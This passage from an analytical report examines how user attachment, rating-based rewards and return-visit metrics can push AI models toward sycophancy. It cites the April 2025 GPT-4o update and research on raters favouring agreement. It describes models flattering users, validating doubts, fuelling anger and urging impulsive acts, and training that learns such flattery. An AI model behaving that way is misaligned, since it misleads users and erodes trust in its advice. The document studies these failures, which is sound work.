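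The remaining factor, choice over time, can explain why Joan keeps returning. Beshears and colleagues give an example of a person who counts anything in the future at half its value. Suppose Joan does the same, and ending a conversation at midnight loses her 4 in company but gains her 6 the next day. At lunchtime both are in the future, so stopping looks worth −2 + 3 = 1, and she plans to stop. At midnight the loss is immediate, so stopping looks worth −4 + 3 = −1, and she carries on. The same reversal can happen every night. The developer can't tell from her choices alone which judgement to respect.

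Failed attempts to stop make a complaint more credible. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of US smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year before starting again. The developer could look for similar attempts by Joan, such as deleting the app or setting a limit and then overriding it.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

To call Joan's midnight choice a mistake, the developer needs some idea of the correct choice. Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Nobody has explained the psychology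 of this inner agent, so its rationality is only an assumption.

In one experiment they use as an example, students who had received a free coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already having the mug seems a poor reason to double its value, but that doesn't show which price is wrong. In another experiment, office workers chose a free snack for the following week. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Joan's priorities also depend on her state when she is choosing. Sleep seems important when she is tired at lunchtime and company when she is lonely at midnight, and it isn't obvious in which mood she thinks more clearly.

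Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. If two suppliers sell the same electricity, someone who wants the cheaper deal but picks the more expensive one has made a mistake. But there is no such objective ranking of company against sleep. Measuring happiness doesn't fully solve the problem, because people's judgements of their own satisfaction depend on what they are thinking about at the time.

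Infante and colleagues also argue that calling people's choices mistakes makes paternalism easier to accept. A company that cuts Joan off at midnight can say it is giving her what she really wants. If she hasn't asked for a limit, it would be more honest for the company to say it is restricting her for her own good, and to defend doing so.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) replies that economists can do without the inner agent if they rely on structural rationality, meaning that a person's attitudes fit together. Joan's attitudes conflict if she intends to be asleep by midnight but knowingly keeps talking until two. She could restore consistency by going to bed or by giving up the intention, so the conflict alone doesn't determine which she should do.

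The critique is strong against a developer that claims to have discovered Joan's real preference, but much weaker against one that helps her with a plan she made herself. If she asks at lunchtime for a midnight limit, the developer only has to accept that people may make plans that bind them later. It doesn't have to prove that she is more truly herself at lunchtime.

Without such a request, the developer could adopt a rule that Beshears and colleagues propose for governments and employers. Under this rule, an institution may steer people only when several kinds of evidence agree and people can ignore the advice. If Joan's complaint, her attempts to stop and her results during the break all suggest that she should use the model less, the developer could turn on a limit that she can turn off. If the evidence conflicts, the developer should not steer her.

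### Stigma and stated preferences

Stigma can make people hide their attachment, and it can also change what they sincerely believe about it. Joan may have heard so often that only sad people talk to chatbots that she now thinks so too. Stigma can also affect her behaviour. Beshears and colleagues note that people use actions as well as words to send signals to others. Joan may close the app whenever her flatmate walks in. The possibility of stigma is therefore a reason to examine her complaint, but not to trust her choices instead.

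The developer can ask a user who is unhappy about her bond with a model what exactly is bad about it. If she says she gets only five hours' sleep because of it, that harm would exist even if nobody disapproved of the bond. If she says it is pathetic, she may be repeating other people's judgement. If she says she hates lying to her sister about it, the secrecy is a real harm, but less shame might help her as much as less use would. The developer should also ask whether the model has encouraged her to think well of the bond, because correcting only for stigma would leave any such influence uncorrected.

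### Attachment as a reason

The developer has so far treated Joan's attachment as evidence of what she wants or what is good for her. Attachment might also be a reason in itself to keep the old model, even if a new one would serve her slightly better. The best-known argument for this kind of bias is *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), in which the philosopher G. A. Cohen defends keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. His grounds are that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, that they can value it for its special relation to them, and that they should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

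Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of a fine statue that someone happily destroys to make a slightly better one. In Cohen's view, that person has treated the first statue as a mere container for beauty. The bias has limits, which Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses as a formula. If the existing thing has value x, its replacement has value y and the bias is worth Δ(x), replacement is right only when

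y − x > Δ(x).

If the old model is worth 70 and the bias is worth 10, a new model worth 75 wouldn't justify replacing it, but one worth 85 would.

Cohen's ground of particular value doesn't carry over well to a commercial model, because it applies only to things that have value in themselves. A model that people use to draft emails is more like the $10 note in Nebel's example, which an identical note can replace without any loss. Some models may have value in themselves as remarkable human creations, and the argument would then support preserving them even if they had no users. But the developer could preserve them by storing copies, which wouldn't help Joan at midnight.

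The idea of accepting things as given also gives a company only a weak reason to keep its own product. The company designed the model and can see its faults, and it would never correct an error if it treated everything it had made as given.

Personal value carries over much better, because people become loyal to commercial products. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, recalls that Coca-Cola replaced its original recipe in 1985 with one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers objected to losing the old drink, not to the taste of the new one, and the company later brought the original back. Nebel argues that it can be rational to prefer something because it is the status quo.

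He also discusses a test for whether such a preference is irrational. If Joan objects to a warmer model, the developer can ask whether she would also object to a colder one. If she would, she needs a reason to think the current level of warmth is best. She may have a good reason, such as having learned to read this model's jokes.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that attachment itself gives people a reason to keep things, because breaking an attachment is painful. The thing doesn't have to be valuable in itself; Cohen, for example, was attached to a pencil eraser that he didn't think especially valuable. Quigley's view also explains why people want lost things back, as GPT-4o's users did after OpenAI withdrew it, whereas Cohen's argument favours whatever exists now. Because attachment to a lost thing usually fades, the reason to restore it should fade too.

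Quigley's version is the most useful for a developer because it doesn't depend on a theory of what AI models are worth. If losing the old model would hurt Joan, that is a reason to keep it, even if the new model makes fewer errors. The developer still has to weigh her pain against the cost of keeping the model and its effects on other people.

Joan's complaint that the bond harms her complicates the argument because, as Bader points out, Cohen never says what to do about existing things that are bad. Quigley allows that attachment can be excessive, and holds that whether we are justified in keeping an attachment depends greatly on the value of its object. If Joan is right, the pain of breaking the bond is a reason to let her withdraw gradually, but a much weaker reason to keep the bond going.

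### Attachment that training produced

A developer may have helped create the attachment it is weighing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions of a model made people sadder to stop using it and more likely to call it a friend. A company could train a model to be warm, then cite users' attachment to it as proof that they wanted warmth.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. Developers usually train a system to maximise a single reward function, a fixed rule that scores the results of its actions. Carroll and colleagues instead let the rule depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so one person may score the same action differently at different times. Developers then have to choose whose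 scores to use. If R(θ, t) is the score that a person in state θ gives to what happens at step t, two of the options are

real-time reward = R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₁, 1) + R(θ₂, 2) + …

initial reward = R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₀, 1) + R(θ₀, 2) + …

Real-time reward scores each moment by the person's view at that moment, much as a service does when it counts clicks. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Over five steps the total is −100 + 4 × 100 = 300. Whenever there are more than two steps, converting him is the best strategy under this reward. A model could similarly gain from making Joan attached if she disliked its intimacy at first and later rewarded it every night.

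Initial reward avoids this by always using the person's starting view, but it can trap people in that view. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even though he would later have questioned them. The result for Joan would depend on when the developer recorded her preferences. If that was on her first day, the model would treat her as someone who wants a tool, even if friendship would have done her good. If it was after six months, the model would keep encouraging a bond that she now wants to leave.

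Using the person's final view doesn't solve the problem either. In another example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily by refusing future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up satisfied with a bad diet that would have horrified her earlier self.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the goal. Each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. They also show that good and bad influence can look the same mathematically. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe someone who dislikes something worthwhile at first and then comes to love it. A developer therefore has to make a moral judgement about how a preference came about.

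*Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws a similar conclusion. If people form preferences while using a system, satisfying those preferences can't show whether the system respects what they want or has shaped it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects the assumption that preferences are the basic thing an AI system should serve. It criticises the view that a system is aligned with a person when it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible. A developer can't apply that definition to Joan until it decides which of her preferences count, and the way it trained the system has affected the answer.

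This problem affects the four standards unequally. It is most serious for choices, because Joan makes them inside the relationship that the developer helped create. Her considered preferences are less affected if she reflects away from the model, but she may do much of that reflection while talking to it. Hours of sleep and calls to her sister are safer evidence, since the developer can measure them without asking what she thinks of the model. A procedure works best if users accept it before they become attached.

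Training produced Joan's attachment, but that doesn't make losing the model hurt any less, so her pain should still count. A developer that helped cause the bond has a greater responsibility for what happens when it ends. It also shouldn't treat the bond as independent evidence that its training was right.

### A rule the developer could adopt

A procedure for asking users is the best starting point, because it doesn't require the developer to identify anyone's true preference. The developer could ask new users whether they want limits on late or lengthy use, without preselecting an answer, and ask again every few months in a form outside the chat. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that required new employees to decide about its savings plan within 30 days. About 95% did so, though some needed repeated reminders.

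Joan is already attached, so the developer can't get her agreement before she becomes attached. It could instead ask her in the daytime whether she wants a limit, after a few days away from the model if she is willing. If she does, the developer should apply the limit and let her loosen it with a day's notice. If she doesn't, it should tell her what its trial found about people like her and leave her access unchanged. It should overrule her only on strong evidence of serious harm, tell her that it is doing so for her own good, and let someone outside the company hear her appeal.

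Developers should use evidence about wellbeing to guide the choices that users can't make individually, such as a model's default warmth. If a change in training makes people more attached to the model without improving their lives, the developer shouldn't count the extra attachment as a success.

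## Training on ratings, choices and return visits

A developer that doesn't want to count attachment as success has to look at what its training rewards. If raters prefer flattery, the reward model can pass that preference on to the finished model. Users also shape the model less directly, when the developer chooses which version to release based on how many of them come back.

### How a comparison becomes a score

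Reward models commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. For two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, it is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

- P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B
- r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, meaning the scores that the reward model gives the two answers
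- d is A's lead in reward
- e is the constant 2.718…

With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Conversely, if A wins a share P of its comparisons with B, its lead is d = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)).

The formula can't separate accuracy from charm because it gives each answer only one score. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B on a tax question, the formula gives A a lead of 1. The lead is the same whether A won because it was right and B was wrong, or because both were right and A began by praising the user's question.

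The reward model also takes the text as input, so over many comparisons it can learn which features raters tend to prefer. But if the accurate answers in the data are mostly also the pleasant ones, the model can fit the raters' choices about as well by scoring pleasantness as by scoring accuracy. The developer therefore needs comparisons in which the accurate answer is the unwelcome one, and raters who can tell that it is accurate. A rater who can't check a tax rule will choose on other grounds, and the formula counts her choice as a judgment of overall quality.

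### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has described a case in which user feedback helped push a model towards flattery. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

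An OpenAI update to GPT-4o that reached all users on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because the user has normally seen only one answer, so she can't compare it with a franker one, and she clicks before acting on the advice.

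OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their feedback and usage with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

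The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on the night of Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second account a few days later, it blamed several changes acting together and added that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Neither account reports a test in which OpenAI removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs signal contributed.

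Most of the remedies OpenAI promised concerned how it reviews models before launch. It said it would treat personality and other behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI promised to change the feedback itself only in its first account, which said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

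### Return visits as a test for release

OpenAI's accounts barely mention return visits, except to list "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that by April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure for the team behind ChatGPT. Their reporting drew on a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

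OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of the April update to ChatGPT and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought its answers contained too much praise and tried too hard to keep conversations going.

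OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. In that case, the company had been warned but had no rule requiring it to act on the warning.

By this account, return visits influenced which version OpenAI released, but nothing in it shows that they were part of the reward. A developer can keep return visits out of training and still select for them when choosing which version to release. Suppose five versions differ only in how much they flatter, and people return more often to the flattering ones. A team that releases the version with the highest return rate will pick the most flattering one. If it builds the next five from that version, the flattery can increase with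 every update. The version OpenAI restored after HH was also too sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged when he complained about "the last couple of" updates.

An OpenAI spokesperson defended the use of return visits as a measure, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they show ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". People often do return because ChatGPT is useful, but they also return out of habit and attachment.

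Commercial pressure on the measure grew after the rollback. In October 2025, according to the same reporters, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Weeks later, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and wanted the company to top LM Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, which cites a Wall Street Journal story. Tangermann interprets this as pursuing engagement even if sycophancy increases. That phrase alone doesn't establish this, because "user signals" could also include error reports.

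### How much raters favour agreement

Votes of this kind reward sycophancy if voters prefer answers that agree with them. The standard evidence that they do came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. The team labelled features of the answers in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons published by Anthropic, and used a regression to see which features were associated with winning. Answers that matched the user's beliefs tended to win.

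*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports later experiments that directly measured how people respond to flattering advice about personal conflicts. AI models endorsed users' actions more often than human advisers did, including when the actions were unsafe or unethical. People nevertheless trusted and preferred the flattering advice, and said they were more willing to use the flattering model again. The experiments recorded this stated intention but did not follow people for months to see whether they returned. The results still suggest how a flattering version of a model could score higher on both ratings and daily return rate in an A/B test.

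These findings don't show how strongly ordinary training data favours flattery, because they don't separate flattery from agreeing with someone who is right. To separate the two, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader judge whether each claim was valid and place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test cases, the grader matched the majority verdict of three human judges 92% of the time.

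The researchers applied the grader to three sets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers acted as users and picked the more helpful of two answers. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted between two answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. The first four columns of figures below are the researchers' own, and the last two come from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to those figures.

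| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, in points | Wins without ties | Reward lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 58.8% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 58.9% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 52.5% | 0.10 |

When one answer in a Chatbot Arena pair was more agreeable than the other, it won 58.9% of the time (28.4 out of every 48.2 comparisons). If the answers differed in nothing else, its lead in reward would be ln(28.4 ÷ 19.8), or about 0.36. The margin in HH-RLHF looks larger because fewer of its pairs had equally agreeable answers, but the lead in reward is almost the same.

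But an agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena may also have come from the better model or been longer, and length was the feature most strongly linked to high ratings in the PRISM data. The 0.36 therefore measures how strongly agreement was associated with winning, but it doesn't show that voters chose the answers for agreeing.

The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of claim. When users made valid factual claims, the preferred answers were more agreeable by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. A developer has no reason to object to that. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a one-sided judgement of someone who wasn't there to reply, the preferred answers were more agreeable by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, but less agreeable by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

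Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That is a fair summary of HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but it understates the preference in Chatbot Arena, where the largest margin among the kinds of claim they single out is 23.4 percentage points. Even if the group with that margin contained no ties, the more agreeable answer won 61.7% of the time, for a reward lead of 0.48. If ties were as common as in the rest of Chatbot Arena, it won about 74% of the votes that weren't ties, for a lead of about 1.06. Chatbot Arena votes on moral advice therefore substantially reward agreeing with people who are wrong.

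The −2.3 for Community Alignment is much less certain. The researchers report results for any group with more than 100 comparisons, but at that dataset's rate of ties, distinguishing −2.3 from zero would take over 2,000 independent comparisons. It is safer to conclude that these annotators showed little preference either way.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets disagree partly because they put people in different roles. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick the answer they like, while annotators for a study of diverse values may think harder about the people an answer affects. High stakes had no consistent effect, so developers can't assume that raters become stricter when flattery could do more damage. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

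### From a small preference to a large change

A reward lead of 0.36 corresponds to winning 59 comparisons in 100. Training can turn this small lead into a much larger difference in behaviour, because the developer wants the model to give answers that score well and doesn't need it to match how often raters preferred each kind of answer.

Developers usually penalise a model during training for moving away from its starting behaviour, with a penalty of strength β. Suppose a model starts by giving agreeable and critical answers equally often, and the agreeable ones earn d more reward than the critical ones. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of an agreeable answer become e^(d/β) to 1.

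| Penalty β | Agreeable answers if d = 0.36 | Agreeable answers if d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 52.5% |
| 0.2 | 85.8% | 62.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 88.1% |

The model agrees about as often as the raters preferred agreement when the penalty is 1, and nearly always when the penalty is weak. Real training doesn't fully reach the ideal balance, so these figures show only the direction and possible size of the effect.

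In practice the preference for agreement competes with other rewards. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's primary signal scored honest criticism 0.5 above flattery, and its thumbs signal scored flattery 1.0 above criticism. If the thumbs signal had a weight of 0.4, criticism would lead by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. At a weight of 0.6, flattery would lead by 0.1. With β at 0.1, that change would raise the share of flattering answers from 27% to 73%. A modest change in weights could therefore make most of a model's answers flattering, even if what users like stayed the same.

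Evidence from real training is less dramatic than the formula suggests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that optimising Claude 2 harder against a model of people's preferences increased some sycophantic features, but not all. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) notes that such studies often left unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both were responsible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't settle this for human preferences, because they examined the comparisons without training a model on them.

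### When an AI model does the judging

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on scores from an AI judge, which developers use because human ratings are slow and expensive. The judge follows a rubric, a written list of what to reward, and the researchers suspected that a rubric for a kindly value could accidentally reward agreement.

The researchers chose 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write a rubric for each. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers also wrote a rubric that rewarded its conceptual opposite.

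They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, under each rubric. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the judge scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The team tested each trained model on about 3,300 messages written to get it to endorse a dubious claim.

After 1,000 training steps, models trained for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposing rubrics. The rate for models trained with a neutral judge was 37.89%, so emphasising a value added about two percentage points and suppressing it removed about one. The gap between opposing rubrics was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew steadily, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, with no sign that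 it had stopped growing.

The researchers picked these 20 values because early checks had shown that judges applying them favoured sycophantic answers. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric's wording can affect a model's behaviour, but not how often developers write rubrics that favour sycophancy. Larger models with other training methods might also be less affected. Developers can easily apply the finding by reading their rubrics and deleting any line that treats correction as unkind.

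### User profiles and memory

A model can also become more agreeable after training because its context includes information about the user. Many services store a summary of each user and add it to that user's conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on the same tempting messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of their fictional author.

Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. In GPT-4o, it went from about 28% to about 46%. Using somebody else's profile made little difference, so the longer prompt alone didn't explain the increase. When a long conversation about science and programming came between the profile and the message, the increase over having no profile shrank to 2.42 points.

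These increases are probably larger than real users would see. The team generated each message around a trait in the invented person's description that would make disagreement awkward, such as pride in being logical. The invented people also expressed their preferences more plainly than real people do. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The results may help explain attachment to an older model. Joan's old model has a long record of her, while a new one may start with nothing. If she finds the old one more understanding, part of the reason may be that it uses this record to agree with her. If she gives such an answer a thumbs-up, her rating goes into the data for the next model. A developer should check for this effect, for example by asking her to compare both models with the same stored profile, and then with none.

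### Learning from instructions or from choices

Joan could also tell the model what she wants, for example by writing "correct me when I'm wrong" in her settings. If she then gives every correction a thumbs-down, the developer has ratings that conflict with her instruction.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared people's stated preferences with their choices in a gambling experiment. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a participant's 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Both agents then predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs. Some of the bonus payments depended on the agents' picks, so participants had a reason to write good instructions.

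The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, the agent with the instructions 71%, and an agent with no information about the participant 65%. Two well-selected choices worked as well as the written instructions. The choices worked better for 46% of participants, the instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

The instructions, which averaged 239 characters, seem to have failed because people found them hard to write. A written description can apparently convey the same information as the choices. When Claude described a participant's preferences from the same 13 choices, its descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, and an agent using them was right 73% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from using the choices themselves. People were also poor at judging which agent did better for them. When one agent outperformed the other, 56% chose the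 better one to act for them, which is not clearly better than chance.

The idea of turning choices into words is useful to a developer, who could show Joan a short description of her preferences drawn from her ratings, such as "you prefer answers that agree with your plans", and ask whether she wants the model to act on it. Whether she said yes or was appalled, the developer would learn something it couldn't learn from her clicks.

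The experiment is a poor guide to whether an agent should follow people's instructions or their choices when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang scored both agents by how well they predicted people's later choices, which favored the agent that learned from choices. By that test, an agent that learned to flatter Joan would beat one that followed her request for correction, because she keeps choosing flattery. Lotteries also involve none of the embarrassment that might distort an instruction about companionship, and little of the late-night temptation that might distort a choice. Ellis and Huang leave both problems to future work.

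Current models resolve such conflicts differently. When the agents' predictions disagreed, Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the choices and the instructions. Claude sided with the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to the companies' training methods, but didn't test that explanation. A developer should deliberately decide whether choices or instructions take priority. When a person may want something in general but dislike it in the moment, as with correction, an explicit instruction deserves more weight than a click, at least until she changes the instruction.

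### Changing what the training rewards

Asking users for ratings later is the remedy closest to what OpenAI promised in April 2025, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the extra appeal of warm versions faded over the month, so ratings from the last week would have rewarded warmth little more than a third as much as those from the first day. OpenAI's two accounts contain no results from the change.

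Later ratings have two weaknesses. A rating given after a month reflects hundreds of answers, and the developer can't tell which of them caused it, so it is better suited to comparing whole versions of a model than to scoring single replies. Later ratings also come only from the people who stayed. Suppose 60 users like a flattering model and rate it 80, while 40 dislike it and rate it 30. The average is 60. If the 40 leave, the average a month later is 80, although nobody has changed their mind. The developer therefore has to survey the people who left as well.

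Another approach is to ask for ratings once the outcome is known. After Joan has filed her tax return or run the code that the model wrote, she can judge whether the answer was right, which she couldn't do when she first read it. This addresses the main weakness of the Bradley–Terry comparison, because an answer that was merely pleasant loses its advantage when it fails. Neither OpenAI's accounts nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments include a test of it, so the case for it here rests on that reasoning. It would be slow, and luck would add noise, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. It would also do little for Joan's nightly conversations about her day, which have no result to check. Advice about a quarrel falls somewhere in between, because a user who felt vindicated that night may think differently if her sister still isn't speaking to her two weeks later.

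Developers can see the trade-off between accuracy and warmth if they score the two separately. One rater, or a fact-checking system, judges whether an answer is correct, and other raters judge its warmth. The developer can then use the warmth scores only to choose between answers that have passed the accuracy check, so warmth can't make up for an error. OpenAI's account gives this arrangement some support, because the company believes that a strong primary signal had been limiting sycophancy until other signals diluted it.

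The experiment with AI judges shows how separate scores could still reward sycophancy if the warmth rubric counts agreement as warm. The rubric should reward a kind correction as highly as kind agreement. The developer can test this by giving the judge pairs of equally gentle answers where only one corrects the user. When a question has no correct answer to check, the warmth score would still almost entirely determine the result.

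A developer that prefers to keep a single score can change the comparisons behind it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data, so that cases in which the user is wrong don't mostly reward agreement. They didn't train a model on rebalanced data, so this proposal is also untested. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a limit during training that stops the model from agreeing with users' stated positions more often than it did before this stage of training, but otherwise keeps it as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. Such a limit can't remove sycophancy that the model already had. It would also need to apply only where the user is wrong, or it could discourage agreement with people who are right.

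OpenAI has since reported that sycophantic answers in its targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report. In early measurements from real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. Training aimed at sycophancy can evidently reduce it a great deal, but the two models differ in many ways, so the figures don't show which change to the training was responsible.

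It makes sense to keep return visits out of the reward, because a visit is even weaker evidence than a thumbs-up of why someone was satisfied. In the trial by Li and colleagues, students were more eager to continue with a chatbot than with a journal, even though the chatbot hadn't eased their loneliness. But the April update shows that excluding return visits from the reward isn't enough. A higher return rate also shouldn't decide between versions when testers have raised a concern.

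Return visits can also affect training through the ratings. Suppose 100 attached users visit 30 times a month, 900 others visit three times, and everyone rates one answer per visit. The attached users are 10% of the total but supply 3,000 of the 5,700 monthly ratings, or 53%. A developer that counts every rating equally is therefore training mainly on the preferences of the users who return most. It can correct this by giving each user the same total weight, but it will then learn more slowly from those who use the model most and know it best.

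The return rate is still worth recording as a warning sign. If it rises after an update but accuracy and later satisfaction do not, the developer should find out what is bringing people back before releasing the update more widely. The developer can also settle some of the open questions about these remedies by training several versions from the same starting model, each with one change to the reward. It can then compare how often the versions agree with users who are wrong, and how users who tried them, including those who left, judge them a month later.

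## Setting a model's warmth and its limits on reliance

Users who miss an old model often complain that its replacement is cold. Before making the new model warmer, a developer should find out whether these users prefer the old model's manner when they can't see which model is answering. If they don't, they may miss something else, such as the old model's name or its record of their past conversations.

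### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, then compared the two in a double-blind test. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations on personal topics, for example to ask for sensitive advice, vent or just chat. Both models answered each prompt, under the labels A and B in random order. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the other 9% a tie.

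Surge calls this a clear preference for GPT-4o, which is too strong. Even if all 850 conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point margin would run from about −1 to 11, so evaluators may have had no overall preference. The difference in sycophancy is much more certain. Evaluators flagged it in 9% of cases for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5.

The evaluators' comments suggest that warmth consists of several qualities. They liked GPT-4o's casual phrasing and emojis, and rated it more emotionally intelligent than GPT-5. But some found its praise unnecessary, and its lack of follow-up questions made it seem dismissive. GPT-5 seemed a better listener because it offered to continue, although its offers were formulaic. Evaluators marked both models as robotic more than half the time. This was partly because the models answered with bulleted lists when people wanted someone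 to listen, which a developer could change without adding praise.

The result was different on a public voting site whose anonymous creator showed visitors unlabelled answers from the same two models. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of visitors who posted their results favoured GPT-5. These visitors chose both to take the test and to publish their scores, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT's users. The site's prompts also included technical problems, while Surge's evaluators kept to personal topics.

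The creator told both models to answer briefly and without formatting, so that people couldn't easily guess which was which. But this also removed much of the manner that GPT-4o's users missed. Surge gave no such instruction, so some of its evaluators may have recognised GPT-4o by its emojis.

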